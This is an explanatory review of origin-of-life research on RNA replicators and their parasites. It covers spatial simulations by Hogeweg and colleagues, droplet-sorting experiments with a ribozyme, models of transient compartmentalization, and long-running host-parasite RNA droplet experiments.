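To separate the effect of enclosure from this benefit, they ran a second version in which a vesicle kept a constant target size as long as it contained at least one parasite. The parasites then evolved to fold less and bind more weakly. Selection now mainly favoured vesicles that lived longer. If parasites are strong enough to destroy the replicases eventually, a vesicle survives longer when they do so slowly, and parasites spread more slowly when they detach from replicases quickly.

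At low mutation rates, the direction of evolution reversed. Parasites inside a vesicle usually stayed mild enough for stable coexistence. Stronger binding, balanced by more folding, restored the balance between replicases and parasites faster after a chance disturbance, which made the vesicle less likely to die. The change between directions was abrupt. In the original version, where folding helped the vesicle grow, parasites evolved to fold more and bind more strongly regardless of the mutation rate.

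### How waves reproduce

On the open surface, the molecules formed travelling waves. Replicases at the front spread into empty space. Parasites followed, multiplied at the replicases' expense and then died out for lack of them, leaving empty space behind the wave. Unlike spirals, which depend on a ring of members that help one another, these waves need only one kind of replicase and one kind of parasite.

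A new wave begins when a few replicases at the front of an old one escape the parasites at its back. At least two must escape, because a replicase cannot copy itself. They start a colony, which turns into a wave when nearby parasites reach it. Milder parasites make an escape more likely and give a small new wave a better chance of growing before the parasites at its back reach its front.

The parasites in a new wave descend from the few that were closest to the colony, so the wave inherits the strength of those few. Waves therefore multiply, differ from one another and pass on their differences, as vesicles do. Hogeweg argued that spirals failed under continual mutation because they do not replicate in this way.

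Parasites in a wave also become more harmful as the wave travels, but an isolated wave can last much longer than a vesicle. Most waves end when they collide with another wave or the edge of the grid. Selection therefore favoured waves that produced more new waves rather than waves that lasted longer. During the simulation, the waves became smaller and more numerous.

The parasites on the surface evolved to fold more and bind more strongly, although folding had no use there. Suppose one parasite has a binding strength of k = 0.6 and never folds, so it binds at a rate of 0.6 and detaches at 0.4. Another has k = 0.9 but is folded half the time, so it binds at 0.45 and detaches at 0.1. The second attacks less often but stays attached four times as long. In a young colony, the rate of attack matters most, and a slower attack gives the replicases time to multiply before the parasites break out.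 Takeuchi and Hogeweg suggest that RNA on a surface could evolve stable folds in this way, and that some of these might later acquire a function.

Selection weakened parasites only up to a point. Waves with very mild parasites leave only small gaps between them, and stronger parasites can spread through these gaps. In one competition between parasites that bound equally well, those that were folded 55 per cent of the time displaced weaker ones that were folded 70 per cent of the time.

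### Size, diffusion and mutation

Takeuchi and Hogeweg then varied the speed of diffusion on the surface and the size at which vesicles divide. Both affect how many replicase and parasite molecules compete locally.

They first switched mutation off and recorded which parasites the replicases could coexist with. Slower diffusion on the surface greatly widened this range of parasites, while smaller vesicles widened it much less. On a surface, a replicase's nearest neighbours are often its own relatives, and slow diffusion makes it harder for a parasite than for another replicase to reach it. A vesicle's membrane gives replicases no such protection against a parasite already inside.

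They then switched mutation on and looked for the highest rate that the population could survive. This limit fell as diffusion became faster or vesicles became larger, and the two curves were very similar. The surface system had much wider ecological stability but not correspondingly greater evolutionary stability, because mutation kept producing stronger parasites until they reached the limit of the survivable range, even when that range was wide. When diffusion was very slow, however, replicases could survive almost any parasite the model allowed, and the tolerable mutation rate rose steeply.

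Large local groups differ less from one another by chance, and they also produce harmful mutants more often, because a vesicle of 1,000 molecules makes about ten times as many copies in a given time as a vesicle of 100. Takeuchi and Hogeweg estimated that a vesicle should hold about 100 replicators to withstand evolving parasites, provided it can grow and divide as fast as its contents multiply. Very small vesicles also failed, probably because too many daughter vesicles lacked a necessary type of replicator.

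They declined to say which structure works better, because they had no obvious way to convert a speed of diffusion into a vesicle size, and folded parasites helped only the vesicles. They also kept the replicase fixed in both models, so it could not become a worse copier or turn into a parasite. The simulations therefore test whether the systems survive evolving parasites, but not whether they survive if the cooperators themselves deteriorate.

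In a preliminary simulation, Takeuchi and Hogeweg modelled fixed compartments, like pores in a rock, that neither grew nor divided and let a few molecules through. Waves formed that typically spanned more than ten compartments, and the population survived because of selection among the waves. This suggests that replicators' protection may not come from walls alone.

In *Simulating the origins of life*, a separate group, Szostak, Synak and colleagues (2017), based a simulation on Takeuchi and Hogeweg's model but described the movement of molecules more realistically. They also found that replicases and parasites can coexist in a spatial system.

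### Parasites that improve the cooperators

In *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation*, Colizzi and Hogeweg (2016) let the previously fixed replicase evolve by allowing each replicase's rate of binding to templates to mutate between 0 and 2. A replicase that rarely binds others does little copying but is more often free to serve as a template.

Without parasites, the binding rate fell to about 0.05, close to the minimum for survival. The population lasted on the surface because any patch where the rate fell further died out, and its neighbours refilled the space. When Colizzi and Hogeweg mixed the population, it died out.

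They then added parasites that bound replicases β times as readily as other replicases did. The replicases evolved to bind more, although stronger parasites might be expected to make copying even less worthwhile. With β between 1.1 and 1.4, the population formed small, disorderly waves, and the binding rate rose moderately. With β of 1.7 or more, the waves were large and stable, and the rate rose to the maximum the model allowed. At 1.5 and 1.6, either result was possible, depending on where the simulation started.

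The reason is the empty space that parasites leave behind. Strong parasites kill almost all the replicases at the back of a wave, so few escape to start new waves, and large areas stay empty. Replicases at the front of a wave then compete to fill these areas. Those that copy their neighbours fastest expand fastest, and the next generation at the front descends from them. This also helps the parasites, which clear still more space.

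Colizzi and Hogeweg confirmed the explanation by removing parasites and creating empty space artificially. Every 50 time units, they cleared four squares of 200 by 200 sites from a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, and the binding rate rose again. When they cleared 16 smaller squares instead, the replicases split into two lineages. One copied others readily and led the expansion into the cleared areas, while the other hardly copied at all and lived behind it as a parasite. A population that starts without parasites can therefore evolve them and still keep its cooperators.

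They also let the parasites evolve. If copying took no time, parasites and replicases both usually evolved to the maximum binding rates the model allowed. Strong parasites and good cooperators can therefore persist together, at least when the strength of both is capped. If copying took longer, a second outcome appeared, with weaker parasites and small, disorderly waves. Molecules lasted about 33 time units on average. When copying took four units, the typical parasite was a worse template than a replicase, and at 4.5 units the parasites weakened until they died out.

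Without the parasites, nothing created the empty space that rewarded good copying, so the replicases could decline and die out. They could also survive if one of their own lineages turned parasitic and restored the waves. With copying times of 4.7 units or more, everything soon died.

These results depend on large waves, which were stable only on grids big enough to hold them. Colizzi and Hogeweg also treated ordinary parasites as a separate class that replicases could not produce by mutation. They based this on earlier simulations with RNA sequences, in which a few mutations could turn a replicase into a parasite, but the parasite needed several more to establish a lasting lineage. Takeuchi and Hogeweg reported those simulations in 2008 in *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems*, where they also argued that parasites can help complexity to evolve if space separates the different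 types of replicator.

### A division of labour between templates and catalysts

The replicases in these models still have to divide their time between copying others and serving as templates. Real RNA may avoid this conflict because it comes in complementary strands. If only one strand acts as a catalyst, the other is always free to serve as a template.

Von der Dunk, Colizzi and Hogeweg (2017), in *Evolutionary Conflict Leads to Innovation*, tested whether such a division would evolve on a surface. They gave each replicator four rates, which set how readily its plus strand and its minus strand each copied a plus or a minus. The four rates started equal and could mutate independently. The result depended on diffusion, which they measured as the average number of steps a molecule takes in its lifetime.

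When molecules took fewer than 40 steps, both strands remained catalysts, but each ended up copying only the other. Between 40 and 70 steps, the minus strand stopped copying and became a template. The plus strand did all the copying, mainly of minus strands, so plus strands greatly outnumbered them. Above 70 steps, the population died out. When von der Dunk and colleagues forced both strands to have the same rates, the population died out above just 30 steps.

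To find out which part of the change mattered, they ran two restricted versions. The population survived up to 40 steps when the strands could differ only as catalysts, and up to 80 when they could differ only as templates. When the strands differ as templates, the one that the replicases rarely copy builds up a large surplus. Good templates are then scarce, so a good catalyst seldom finds one and spends little time copying. When a patch of the surface becomes empty, using the surplus strands as templates even slightly more often speeds up copying considerably, so the population can refill the patch before the extinction spreads.

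Letting the strands differ as catalysts helped less, but it did increase the population. In a test with the same average catalytic rate, replicators with one active and one inactive strand grew faster than symmetrical ones where molecules were sparse and slower where they were crowded. Both responses are useful, because fast copying helps fill empty space, while in a crowd molecules benefit from remaining available as templates.

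Takeuchi, Hogeweg and Kaneko (2017), in *The origin of a primordial genome through spontaneous symmetry breaking*, found a similar division inside vesicles. Selection among vesicles favoured more catalysis, while selection among the molecules inside them favoured less. One strand remained catalytic and became numerous, like an enzyme, while the other lost its activity and became rare, like a genome. According to von der Dunk and colleagues, this division raised the maximum vesicle size at which cooperation survived from 2,000 molecules to 7,500. These sizes can't be compared directly with the 100 or so molecules of the 2009 model, because the free riders here were replicases that had lost activity, not a separate class of parasites.

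In *The origin of the central dogma through conflicting multilevel selection*, Takeuchi and Kaneko (2019) obtained molecules in which information passed from genomes to enzymes but not back. This separation removes much of the reward for free riding, because an enzyme that never serves as a template can't leave more descendants by working less.

Von der Dunk and colleagues made the division easier to evolve by ignoring chemistry. Any strand and its complement could both be good catalysts, and mutation could change each rate without affecting the others. But they did not build in the division itself or reward it directly. In their simulations, the division also helped waves form when diffusion was fast. Existing waves could survive faster diffusion than a new population could. Waves that had formed at 70 diffusion steps survived an increase to 80, whereas a population that began at 80 died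 out before any waves appeared. They suggest that early replicators may have needed slow diffusion on a surface to get started, and could then have spread to places where molecules mixed faster.

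## Temporary compartments: the droplet-sorting experiment and its theory (2016–2019)

In transient compartmentalization, replicators are enclosed for one period of growth, the contents of all the compartments are mixed, and the cycle starts again. This creates temporary groups like Wilson's trait groups. It is simpler than using waves or dividing vesicles because it requires neither slow diffusion nor division, and droplets of water in oil make it practical in a laboratory. Matsumura, Kun and colleagues (2016), in *Transient compartmentalization of RNA replicators prevents extinction due to parasites*, used such droplets to test whether temporary groups can protect a useful RNA from mutants that copy faster.

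### The experiment

The useful RNA was 362 letters long and consisted of a ribozyme inserted into the midivariant, an RNA that Qβ replicase copies. The ribozyme cuts another RNA, which the experimenters supplied in a form that glows orange once cut, so orange light showed that working ribozymes were present. Because the experimenters also supplied the replicase and the building blocks, the ribozyme did nothing to help copying. Its activity stood in for any function that benefits a whole compartment. Mutants that lost the ribozyme were shorter and were copied faster.

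Matsumura and colleagues compared three conditions, running each twice. In the first, the RNA multiplied in bulk, meaning in an undivided solution. In the other two, it multiplied in about a million droplets of 12 picolitres (trillionths of a litre) each. The mean number of RNA molecules per droplet at the start of a round, λ, was initially about 0.4, so about two thirds of the droplets held no RNA. After three hours, the experimenters pooled the RNA from all the droplets in one condition. In the other, they first sorted the droplets by machine and pooled the RNA only from those that glowed orange above a set threshold. They then put a small amount of the pooled RNA, about 1.5 million molecules at first, into fresh solution for the next round.

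Compartments alone only delayed the ribozyme's displacement by shorter RNAs. In bulk, the shorter RNAs had displaced it by round 4, while in unsorted droplets it had essentially disappeared by round 7. Among droplets in which RNA had multiplied, the share containing active ribozymes fell from more than 87 per cent in round 1 to less than 0.05 per cent by round 9.

With sorting, more than 86 per cent of the RNA-filled droplets were still active at round 9. Parasites were also present and were more diverse than in bulk.

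The experimenters also ran a test with parasites in the majority at the start, mixing one part ribozyme with four parts of a parasite that copied 1.46 times as fast and setting λ to about 0.6. The ribozyme's share of the RNA rose from 0.19 to 0.92 by round 3 and then levelled off. Sorting therefore increased the ribozymes' share even when parasites greatly outnumbered them, rather than only slowing their decline.

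The balance depended on how many molecules shared a droplet. In round 8 of one experiment, with λ at 4.4, the ribozyme's share was 0.78. The experimenters then ran round 9 at two values of λ, and the share fell to 0.28 at a λ of 6.9 and rose to 0.83 at a λ of 0.6.

Droplets fill at random, so the number of molecules in each follows a Poisson distribution. The probability that a droplet starts with n molecules is λⁿe^(−λ)/n!, and the share of occupied droplets that start with exactly one is

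λ/(e^λ − 1)

When λ, the mean number of molecules per droplet, is 0.6, 73 per cent of occupied droplets start with exactly one molecule, but only 0.6 per cent do when λ is 7. A ribozyme that starts alone has no parasite in its droplet unless a copying error produces one. At low λ, many droplets therefore contain almost only ribozymes or almost only parasites. At high λ, nearly every droplet starts with several molecules, and the sorter can't keep the ribozymes without also keeping the parasites that share their droplets.

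### A model of the cycle

*Selection Dynamics in Transient Compartmentalization* (Blokhuis, Lacoste and colleagues, 2018) describes this cycle using the parasite's relative amplification, the chance that a droplet passes sorting, and λ.

The relative amplification, Λ, is the number of copies that one parasite leaves by the end of exponential growth, divided by the number that one ribozyme leaves. If ribozymes grow at rate α and parasites at rate γ for a time T, then

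Λ = exp((γ − α)T)

A droplet that starts with m ribozymes among n molecules ends with a ribozyme share of

x̄ = m/[m + (n − m)Λ]

A droplet contained about 2.6 million molecules of replicase, and RNA grew exponentially until there was about as much of it as replicase, which takes about 21.4 doublings from a single molecule. After that, the amount of replicase limits copying, and the proportions of ribozyme and parasite stop changing. Over so many doublings, an RNA that is copied modestly faster can greatly outnumber a slower one. Blokhuis and colleagues calculated Λ for three parasites from the experiment. The last column below shows the value of x̄ that the formula gives for a droplet that starts with one ribozyme and one parasite.

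| RNA | Relative copying speed | Doubling time in seconds | Length in letters | Λ | Final ribozyme share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribozyme | 1.00 | 25.0 | 362 | 1 | – |
| Longest parasite | 1.21 | 20.7 | 245 | 13 | 7% |
| Middle parasite | 1.46 | 17.1 | 223 | 107 | 0.9% |
| Shortest parasite | 1.71 | 14.6 | 129 | 473 | 0.2% |

The selection function, f(x̄), gives the chance that a droplet with a final ribozyme share of x̄ passes sorting. Blokhuis and colleagues chose an S-shaped function compatible with the experiment. Half of droplets with a 25 per cent ribozyme share pass, as do about 95 per cent of those with a 40 per cent share. Sorting is imperfect, so 0.67 per cent of droplets with no ribozymes also pass.

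If ribozymes make up a share x of the pool at the start of a round, their share at the start of the next is

x′ = ⟨x̄·f(x̄)⟩/⟨f(x̄)⟩

where the angle brackets mean an average over all the ways in which occupied droplets can fill. Repeating this calculation gives the long-term outcome. In most cases, it is enough to know what happens when either type is rare. If only one type gains when rare, it excludes the other, and if both do, they coexist. If neither does, the winner depends on the starting mixture.

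### Severe parasites

Suppose that parasites copy so fast that a single one takes over any droplet it enters. A rare ribozyme then has a good chance of passing the sorting only if it starts alone. Every full droplet holds about the same amount of RNA, so in one round the ribozymes' share changes by a factor of

x′/x = [λ/(e^λ − 1)]·[f(1)/f(0)]

The first bracket is the share of occupied droplets that start with one molecule. The second is the chance that a pure ribozyme droplet passes the sorting divided by the chance that a pure parasite droplet does, which is about 149. Rare ribozymes therefore gain as long as more than one occupied droplet in 149 starts with a single molecule, which is true if λ is below 6.95.

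Rare parasites are in a different position, because almost every droplet they enter also contains ribozymes or would otherwise have been empty. Their share changes by a factor of

[λ/(1 − e^(−λ))]·[f(0)/f(1)]

This stays below 1 until λ reaches about 149. Sorting therefore eliminates severe parasites from any starting mixture if λ is below 6.95. Between 6.95 and 149, it does so only if the parasites start out rare enough. Above 149, the parasites always take over.

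More accurate sorting helps only a little. If only one parasite droplet in 10,000 passed, the lower limit would rise from 6.95 to 11.7, because droplets with a single founder become exponentially rarer as λ increases.

The same formulas show why unsorted droplets delay a parasite takeover. Without sorting, f(1) and f(0) are equal, so rare parasites always gain. Their share grows by a third in each round when λ is 0.6, and fivefold when λ is 5. In bulk, a parasite that copies 1.46 times as fast as the ribozyme increases more than a hundredfold relative to it in a single round.

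For the test that began with four parasites per ribozyme, the model predicts that ribozymes reach a 96 per cent share after one round and then eliminate the parasites. In the experiment, their share levelled off at 92 per cent. The ribozymes kept producing new parasites by mutation, which the model leaves out, and this probably explains at least part of the difference.

### Mild parasites

Matsumura and colleagues distinguished "hard" parasites from "soft" ones, which replicate only slightly faster than the ribozyme. They simulated the experiment with ten parasites that arose by mutation and replicated at different speeds. In bulk and in unsorted droplets, the fastest parasite took over, replicating 1.60 times as fast as the ribozyme. In sorted droplets, the most common parasite replicated only 1.18 times as fast. They confirmed experimentally that soft parasites were more frequent in sorted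 droplets than in bulk.

If a droplet starts with six ribozymes and one parasite that copies 1.18 times as fast as the ribozymes, Λ is about 10. The droplet ends with 38 per cent ribozymes and has a 94 per cent chance of passing the sorting. If the parasite copies 1.60 times as fast, Λ is about 260, the droplet ends with only 2 per cent ribozymes, and its chance of passing is about 1 per cent. The faster parasite makes more copies in the droplet, but the sorting usually removes them all.

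The mild parasite depends on ribozymes outnumbering it in its droplet. A droplet it shares with only one ribozyme has a 4 per cent chance of passing. In the recursion, at a λ of 7, a rare mild parasite's share grows about 3.6-fold in each round, while a rare severe parasite's share falls about thirteenfold. At a λ of 0.6, the mild parasite's share also falls, about 19-fold.

Sorting also turned the shorter RNAs into true parasites. In bulk, they were just faster competitors, like those in Spiegelman's test tubes. In sorted droplets, they needed ribozymes to reach the next round, except when sorting errors let them through. Matsumura and colleagues compare the mild ones to well-adapted parasites that do not kill their host. They suggest that some might evolve new functions that benefit the group, as duplicated genes do, but the experiment did not test this.

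Whether a parasite is mild or severe also depends on how long growth lasts. The parasite that copies 1.46 times as fast has a Λ of 107 after 21.4 of its own doublings, but only 3 after five. Mixing the droplets sooner would make every parasite milder. This would protect the ribozymes within each droplet, but it would also make infected droplets harder to separate from healthy ones.

As λ becomes very large, each droplet resembles a bulk solution, and ribozymes can persist only if Λ is below about 1 + 19.9/λ. With 100 molecules per droplet, this limit is 1.2, so even the mildest parasite in the table would drive the ribozymes to extinction.

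Large groups endanger cooperators because parasites copy faster within them. Zadorin and Rondelez (2017), in *Natural selection in compartmentalized environment with reshuffling*, modelled droplets in which all types copy at the same rate. Each droplet makes copies in proportion to the total activity of its molecules and divides them equally among the molecules' lineages. The most active type wins at any λ, but selection weakens as droplets fill because a molecule's own activity accounts for only 1/n of its success in a droplet of n molecules. This fraction averages (1 − e^(−λ))/λ, which is 0.75 at a λ of 0.6 and 0.14 at 7.

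### Random copying and mutation

The 2018 model treats growth as perfectly regular, although chance could matter a great deal when a droplet starts with one or two molecules. Blokhuis, Nghe and colleagues (2019) calculated the effect of this randomness in *The generality of transient compartmentalization and its associated error thresholds*. If a droplet starts with one ribozyme and one parasite that copy equally fast, and copying takes a single random step, whichever type copies first gains a large lead. The final ribozyme share then averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.29. But RNA copying adds hundreds of letters one at a time, and the random delays largely cancel out. For molecules of 362 letters, the standard deviation is only about 0.02, so the 2018 model is a good approximation. The small remaining randomness slightly favours the ribozymes.

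Temporary compartments can also tolerate more failures than dividing ones. When a vesicle divides, at least half of the daughters must survive on average, or the population shrinks. A droplet that grows from one molecule to about a million makes enough RNA to start about a million new droplets, so in principle the population can continue even if only about one in a million passes the sorting.

Mutation has a greater effect than random copying. Because ribozymes keep producing parasites, the parasites can no longer be completely excluded. Either the two types coexist or, above an error threshold, the ribozymes die out.

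The threshold is easiest to derive when λ is so low that almost every occupied droplet starts with one molecule. A droplet that starts with a ribozyme ends with a ribozyme share of x̄, which is less than 1 because of mutation. Ribozymes persist if

x̄·f(x̄) > f(0)

With the selection function fitted to the experiment, this requires x̄ to be above about 11 per cent. If mutants copy exactly as fast as ribozymes, x̄ is about exp(−0.69gμL), where g is the number of doublings, μ the error rate per letter and L the number of letters in which an error destroys the function. Ribozymes therefore persist if

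L < 3.2/(gμ)

In bulk, Eigen's formula gives a limit of zero in this case because the ribozyme has no advantage in copying speed. Sorting therefore preserves a sequence that would otherwise disappear. This supports the conclusion of Blokhuis and colleagues that selection among groups can relax the error threshold without cell division.

The benefit depends on how accurately molecules are copied and how long each round of growth lasts. With 21.4 doublings and Qβ replicase's three errors per 10,000 letters, the limit on ribozyme length is about 490 letters, more than the ribozyme in the experiment needed. At an error rate of one per cent, the limit is only about 15 letters, though shortening growth to five doublings would raise it to about 63. Temporary compartments would therefore have helped the earliest replicators much more if the contents mixed often. All these limits are lower if mutants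 copy faster than ribozymes, as they did in the experiment.

Compartments without sorting can even harm useful replicators. If ribozymes copy faster than parasites, as in Eigen's original model, they can make up for mutation in bulk by outgrowing the parasites. But at very low λ, most parasites start alone and fill their droplets without competition. Mutation adds more parasites in every round, and the ribozymes eventually die out.

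### Selection without a sorting machine

A limitation is that the experimenters did the sorting. They chose an activity, measured it and discarded the droplets that lacked it, although the activity itself did not help a droplet survive. The results show that selection among temporary groups can control parasites, but not that such selection would have occurred on the early Earth. Blokhuis and colleagues regard the experiment as a model system, "not as an exact instance of a prebiotic scenario".

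Matsumura and colleagues replied that this selection could happen in nature without a sorter, as long as groups with more useful replicators contributed more molecules to the next pool. Science News' *Early RNA may have used isolation strategy to defeat useless mutants* compares the sorting to the death of a cell whose RNA can't catalyse reactions. Blokhuis and colleagues suggest that some molecules might stabilise a vesicle, help it take in building blocks, or bind metal ions that would otherwise speed up the breakdown of its contents. But the benefit must stay mainly within the compartment, because a useful product that leaks into neighbouring compartments also helps the parasites there.

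A replicase meets this condition more directly, because a group without one makes no copies. Laurent, Peliti and Lacoste (2019), in *Survival of Self-Replicating Molecules under Transient Compartmentalization with Natural Selection*, modelled replicases that copy both themselves and parasites, with no sorting. A compartment with at least one replicase grows until it has used up its building blocks, while one with only parasites doesn't grow.

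If parasites are severe and each growing compartment makes many copies, a rare parasite's share changes by a factor of about λ in each round. Parasites therefore die out if there is less than one molecule per compartment on average. Above that, the two types coexist, and the replicases' share settles at the solution below 1 of

x = e^(−λ(1 − x))

This is 20 per cent when λ is 2 but only 0.7 per cent when λ is 5. Replicases never disappear in the model, because a few always start without parasites and then multiply enormously. This result assumes an infinite number of compartments. With a limited number, replicases this rare could die out by chance.

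The model also lets a lone replicase copy itself, which is reasonable for RNA that encodes a copying enzyme, as the hosts in later droplet experiments do. But a ribozyme that can't be a copier and a template at the same time would need a second copy of itself in its compartment, and at low λ it would rarely have one.

*Emergent cooperative behavior in transient compartments* (Arenzon and Peliti, 2023) also replaced sorting with differences in growth. In its model, cooperators bear a cost to provide a benefit, and groups with more cooperators grow larger. Free riders take over every mixed group, so cooperators survive only in groups that start with no free riders. If the benefit is twice the cost and a group can grow to at most 100 members, only cooperators remain when λ is below about 3.7, the two types coexist between 3.7 and 4.6, and only free riders remain above 4.6.

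A greater benefit can hurt the cooperators. A group that starts with two cooperators and two free riders ends with 8 free riders if the benefit is twice the cost, but with 64 if it is five times the cost. Groups made up only of cooperators gain nothing from the greater benefit, because they reach the maximum of 100 in either case. Variation in group size also matters. If every group starts with the same number of members, and that number is greater than one, a rare cooperator always shares its group with free riders and can't increase.

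These models work without external sorting but still need suitable compartments. Mizuuchi and Ichihashi (2021), in *Primitive Compartmentalization for the Sustainable Replication of Genetic Molecules*, think that water-in-oil droplets were probably absent from the early Earth. They review alternatives including airborne droplets, pores in the rock of hydrothermal vents, and pockets of salty liquid in ice. Ice could repeat the cycle by freezing at night, which would separate molecules, and thawing by day, which would mix them with fresh building blocks. This mixing would probably be less thorough than in a laboratory, and *compositional memory matters for early molecular systems* (2026) drops the assumption that mixing is complete.

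Some natural settings might also do part of the sorting. Mizuuchi and Ichihashi report that several minerals bind longer RNAs more strongly than shorter ones, among RNAs of up to 24 letters. If longer molecules behave the same way, a mineral surface could retain ribozymes while water washed away the shortest parasites, which tend to be the most severe. This would work much less well against mild parasites, which are closer to the ribozyme in length, and it could not remove a full-length mutant that had lost its function.

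## Long-running droplet experiments: coexistence and extinction (2012–2026)

The sorting experiment needed a machine to favour useful RNA because the experimenters supplied the copying enzyme to every droplet. Norikazu Ichihashi, Tetsuya Yomo and colleagues removed that need by using RNA that encodes its own copying enzyme. Their host RNA is about 2,000 letters long and carries the gene for the catalytic part of Qβ replicase. Ribosomes and other *E. coli* components in the solution make protein from the gene. The parasites are RNAs of about 220 letters that lack the gene, and the replicase copies them much faster than it copies hosts.

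As in the model by Laurent and colleagues, nothing multiplies in a droplet with only parasites, except perhaps briefly if some enzyme is left over from an earlier round. Droplets with only hosts fill with hosts, while droplets with both fill mainly with parasites, so when the droplets mix, most new hosts come from droplets that had no parasites. Selection results from the chemistry itself, so the experimenters can carry droplets over to the next round without checking what is in them.

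They also do not have to add parasites, which arise from the hosts, probably when RNA molecules break and rejoin without the gene. In an earlier long experiment, the group had to keep the host concentration as low as possible to prevent parasites from arising. According to *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, experiments by Yohsuke Bansho and colleagues in 2012 and 2016 showed that compartments help hosts replicate despite parasites.

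### The same RNA in bulk and in droplets

In *Host–parasite oscillation dynamics and evolution in a compartmentalized RNA replication system*, Bansho, Furubayashi and colleagues (2016) started with hosts alone at a concentration of 1 nanomolar, or about 600 million molecules per microlitre. They let the RNA multiply for five hours, diluted it fivefold with fresh solution and repeated the cycle. They ran one series in bulk and the other in droplets about 2 micrometres across. In the droplet series, a homogeniser thoroughly mixed the contents of the old and new droplets between rounds.

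In both the bulk and droplet series, parasites appeared within ten hours and soon outnumbered hosts about a hundredfold. Hosts then multiplied too slowly to make up for the dilution, and both hosts and parasites declined. In bulk, both fell below the detection limit, and neither recovered in five more rounds. In droplets, both began to recover after 45 hours, increased until 70 hours and then declined again.

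The recovery began when RNA was very scarce. One molecule in a droplet of this size is a concentration of about 0.4 nM. If the whole solution contains 0.001 nM of hosts and 0.1 nM of parasites, one droplet in 400 holds a host, and the average droplet holds 0.25 parasites. A host then has a 78 per cent chance of being in a droplet without parasites, even though parasites outnumber hosts a hundred to one.

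Enclosure also keeps the enzyme close to the RNA that encodes it. In bulk, the replicase at this stage was below 0.01 nM, too dilute to encounter RNA often. In a droplet with one host, it could reach about 0.4 nM. Dilution of the enzyme therefore contributed to the extinction in bulk, along with parasites, by preventing a recovery.

Bansho and colleagues also ran single rounds from many starting concentrations. In droplets, hosts increased selectively when both types were scarce and parasites outnumbered hosts, while in bulk neither type increased under these conditions. This is better evidence of coexistence than the oscillation, because a population can go through one or two cycles before it collapses.

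### How the hosts became resistant

Bansho and colleagues continued the droplet series to 43 rounds, or 215 hours. Host concentration fell to about 0.001 nM at its first two low points, but the next two low points were roughly 100 and 1,000 times higher. In the last few rounds, hosts outnumbered parasites, although the measurement method may have underestimated the parasites.

To find out what had changed, they mixed hosts with a hundred times as many parasites. Parasites overwhelmed the original host, but a host from the end of the experiment multiplied to almost the same level as the parasites. They then purified the replicase each host encoded. The original replicase copied mainly parasites, whichever host was present. With the evolved replicase, either host multiplied and parasites were undetectable.

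The resistance therefore came from the enzyme rather than from a better template. An RNA that encodes a better copying enzyme gains no advantage in a well-mixed solution, but within a droplet, the enzyme mostly copies that RNA and its descendants. Yoshiyama, Ichii and colleagues (2018), in *Automated in vitro evolution of a translation-coupled RNA replication system*, give this link between gene and enzyme as one reason the system needs compartments.

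As the enzyme evolved resistance to parasites, it also became less efficient at copying hosts. Bansho and colleagues measured copying efficiency, which determines how fast the enzyme copies scarce RNA. The evolved enzyme's efficiency was about 2,100 times lower than the original's for parasites and about seven times lower for hosts. (They print the second figure as 74, but their measurements give 7.4, which also fits their description of the loss as "modest".) The original enzyme copied parasites about five times as efficiently as hosts, whereas the evolved one copied hosts about 55 times as efficiently as parasites.

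These measurements used one common parasite. Bansho and colleagues left open whether parasites could later evolve to be copied by the new enzyme, so 215 hours of coexistence did not establish evolutionary stability.

### The washout-and-mixing model

Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2018), in *Sustainability of a Compartmentalized Host-Parasite Replicator System under Periodic Washout-Mixing Cycles*, used simulations to find out when such a population survives. Within a droplet, the numbers of hosts, H, and parasites, P, grow as

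dH/dt = k_H·H²·(N − H − P)/N

dP/dt = k_P·H·P·(N − H − P)/N

N is the number of molecules that the droplet's nutrients can support. Both equations contain an additional factor of H because hosts do all the copying. The rate constants, based on the group's experiments, are 0.091 per minute for hosts and 0.480 for parasites. Dividing one equation by the other gives

P/P₀ = (H/H₀)^(k_P/k_H)

where P₀ and H₀ are the starting numbers. The exponent is about 5.3, so by the time the hosts have doubled, parasites have increased almost fortyfold.

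With N = 60, a host alone in a droplet fills it with 60 hosts during the 15 minutes of growth. If the host shares the droplet with one parasite, the droplet ends with about 2 hosts and 58 parasites. At the end of each cycle, washout removes a fixed fraction of the droplets at random and replaces them with fresh droplets that contain no RNA. If washout removes half the droplets, a host that starts with one parasite barely replaces itself, and a host that starts with two does not. The population therefore needs a continuing supply of droplets that contain hosts but no parasites.

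Mixing provides this supply, but it also spreads parasites. In each mixing event, two random droplets fuse and split again, and each molecule goes to either droplet with equal probability. Furubayashi and Ichihashi varied the number of these events with 6,000 droplets and a washout of one half:

| Mixing events per droplet in each cycle | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Extinction | Hosts reach fresh droplets too slowly to make up for washout |
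| 1 | Survival | Hosts reach enough fresh droplets, and parasites do not reach all of them |
| 2 | Extinction after about 60 cycles | Parasites reach every droplet that contains hosts |
| 6 | Survival, with large oscillations | Repeated splitting separates some hosts from their parasites |

Hosts die out at a lower level of mixing but survive at the highest because intense mixing spreads the parasites so thinly that some hosts end up alone. If a host shares a droplet with 58 parasites and almost all other droplets are empty, each mixing event with an empty droplet leaves about half the parasites with the host. After two events, the chance that none is left is (3/4)^58, or about 1 in 18 million. After six, it is (63/64)^58, or 40 per cent. Moderate mixing therefore spreads parasites to other droplets without freeing many hosts.

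This works only if there are many droplets, because parasites are abundant and hosts are rare before each recovery. With 100 droplets, the population died out under most conditions. With 1,500 or 3,000, it survived in two separate ranges of mixing, one low and one high, and with 6,000 these ranges merged under some washout conditions. The nutrient level, N, also had to be moderate. If it was very low, hosts multiplied too little to make up for washout, but if it was high, infected droplets released more parasites and survival became less common.

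The droplets in this model do not reproduce, so selection acts only through the number of molecules each droplet contributes to the mixture. With unlimited mixing, the model closely resembles Wilson's trait groups.

Furubayashi and Ichihashi think the laboratory system survived because it had about 10 billion droplets, each with nutrients for no more than 1,000 to 10,000 RNAs. This extrapolates well beyond their simulations, which had at most 6,000 droplets, each with nutrients for at most 100 molecules. Parasites kept arising in the simulations, but always with the same strength, and hosts did not evolve, so the model gives conditions for ecological stability over the 500 cycles of the longest runs.

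### Coexistence over 1,200 hours

Hosts and parasites coexisted for longer in the manual experiments. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* reports that they had diversified into several lineages by 2020. In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022) continued the transfers and ended with five coexisting lineages. Replication remained stable for more than 240 generations while both hosts and parasites continued to evolve. If each five-hour round counts as one generation, coexistence lasted at least 1,200 hours, more than five times as long as in the 2016 experiment.

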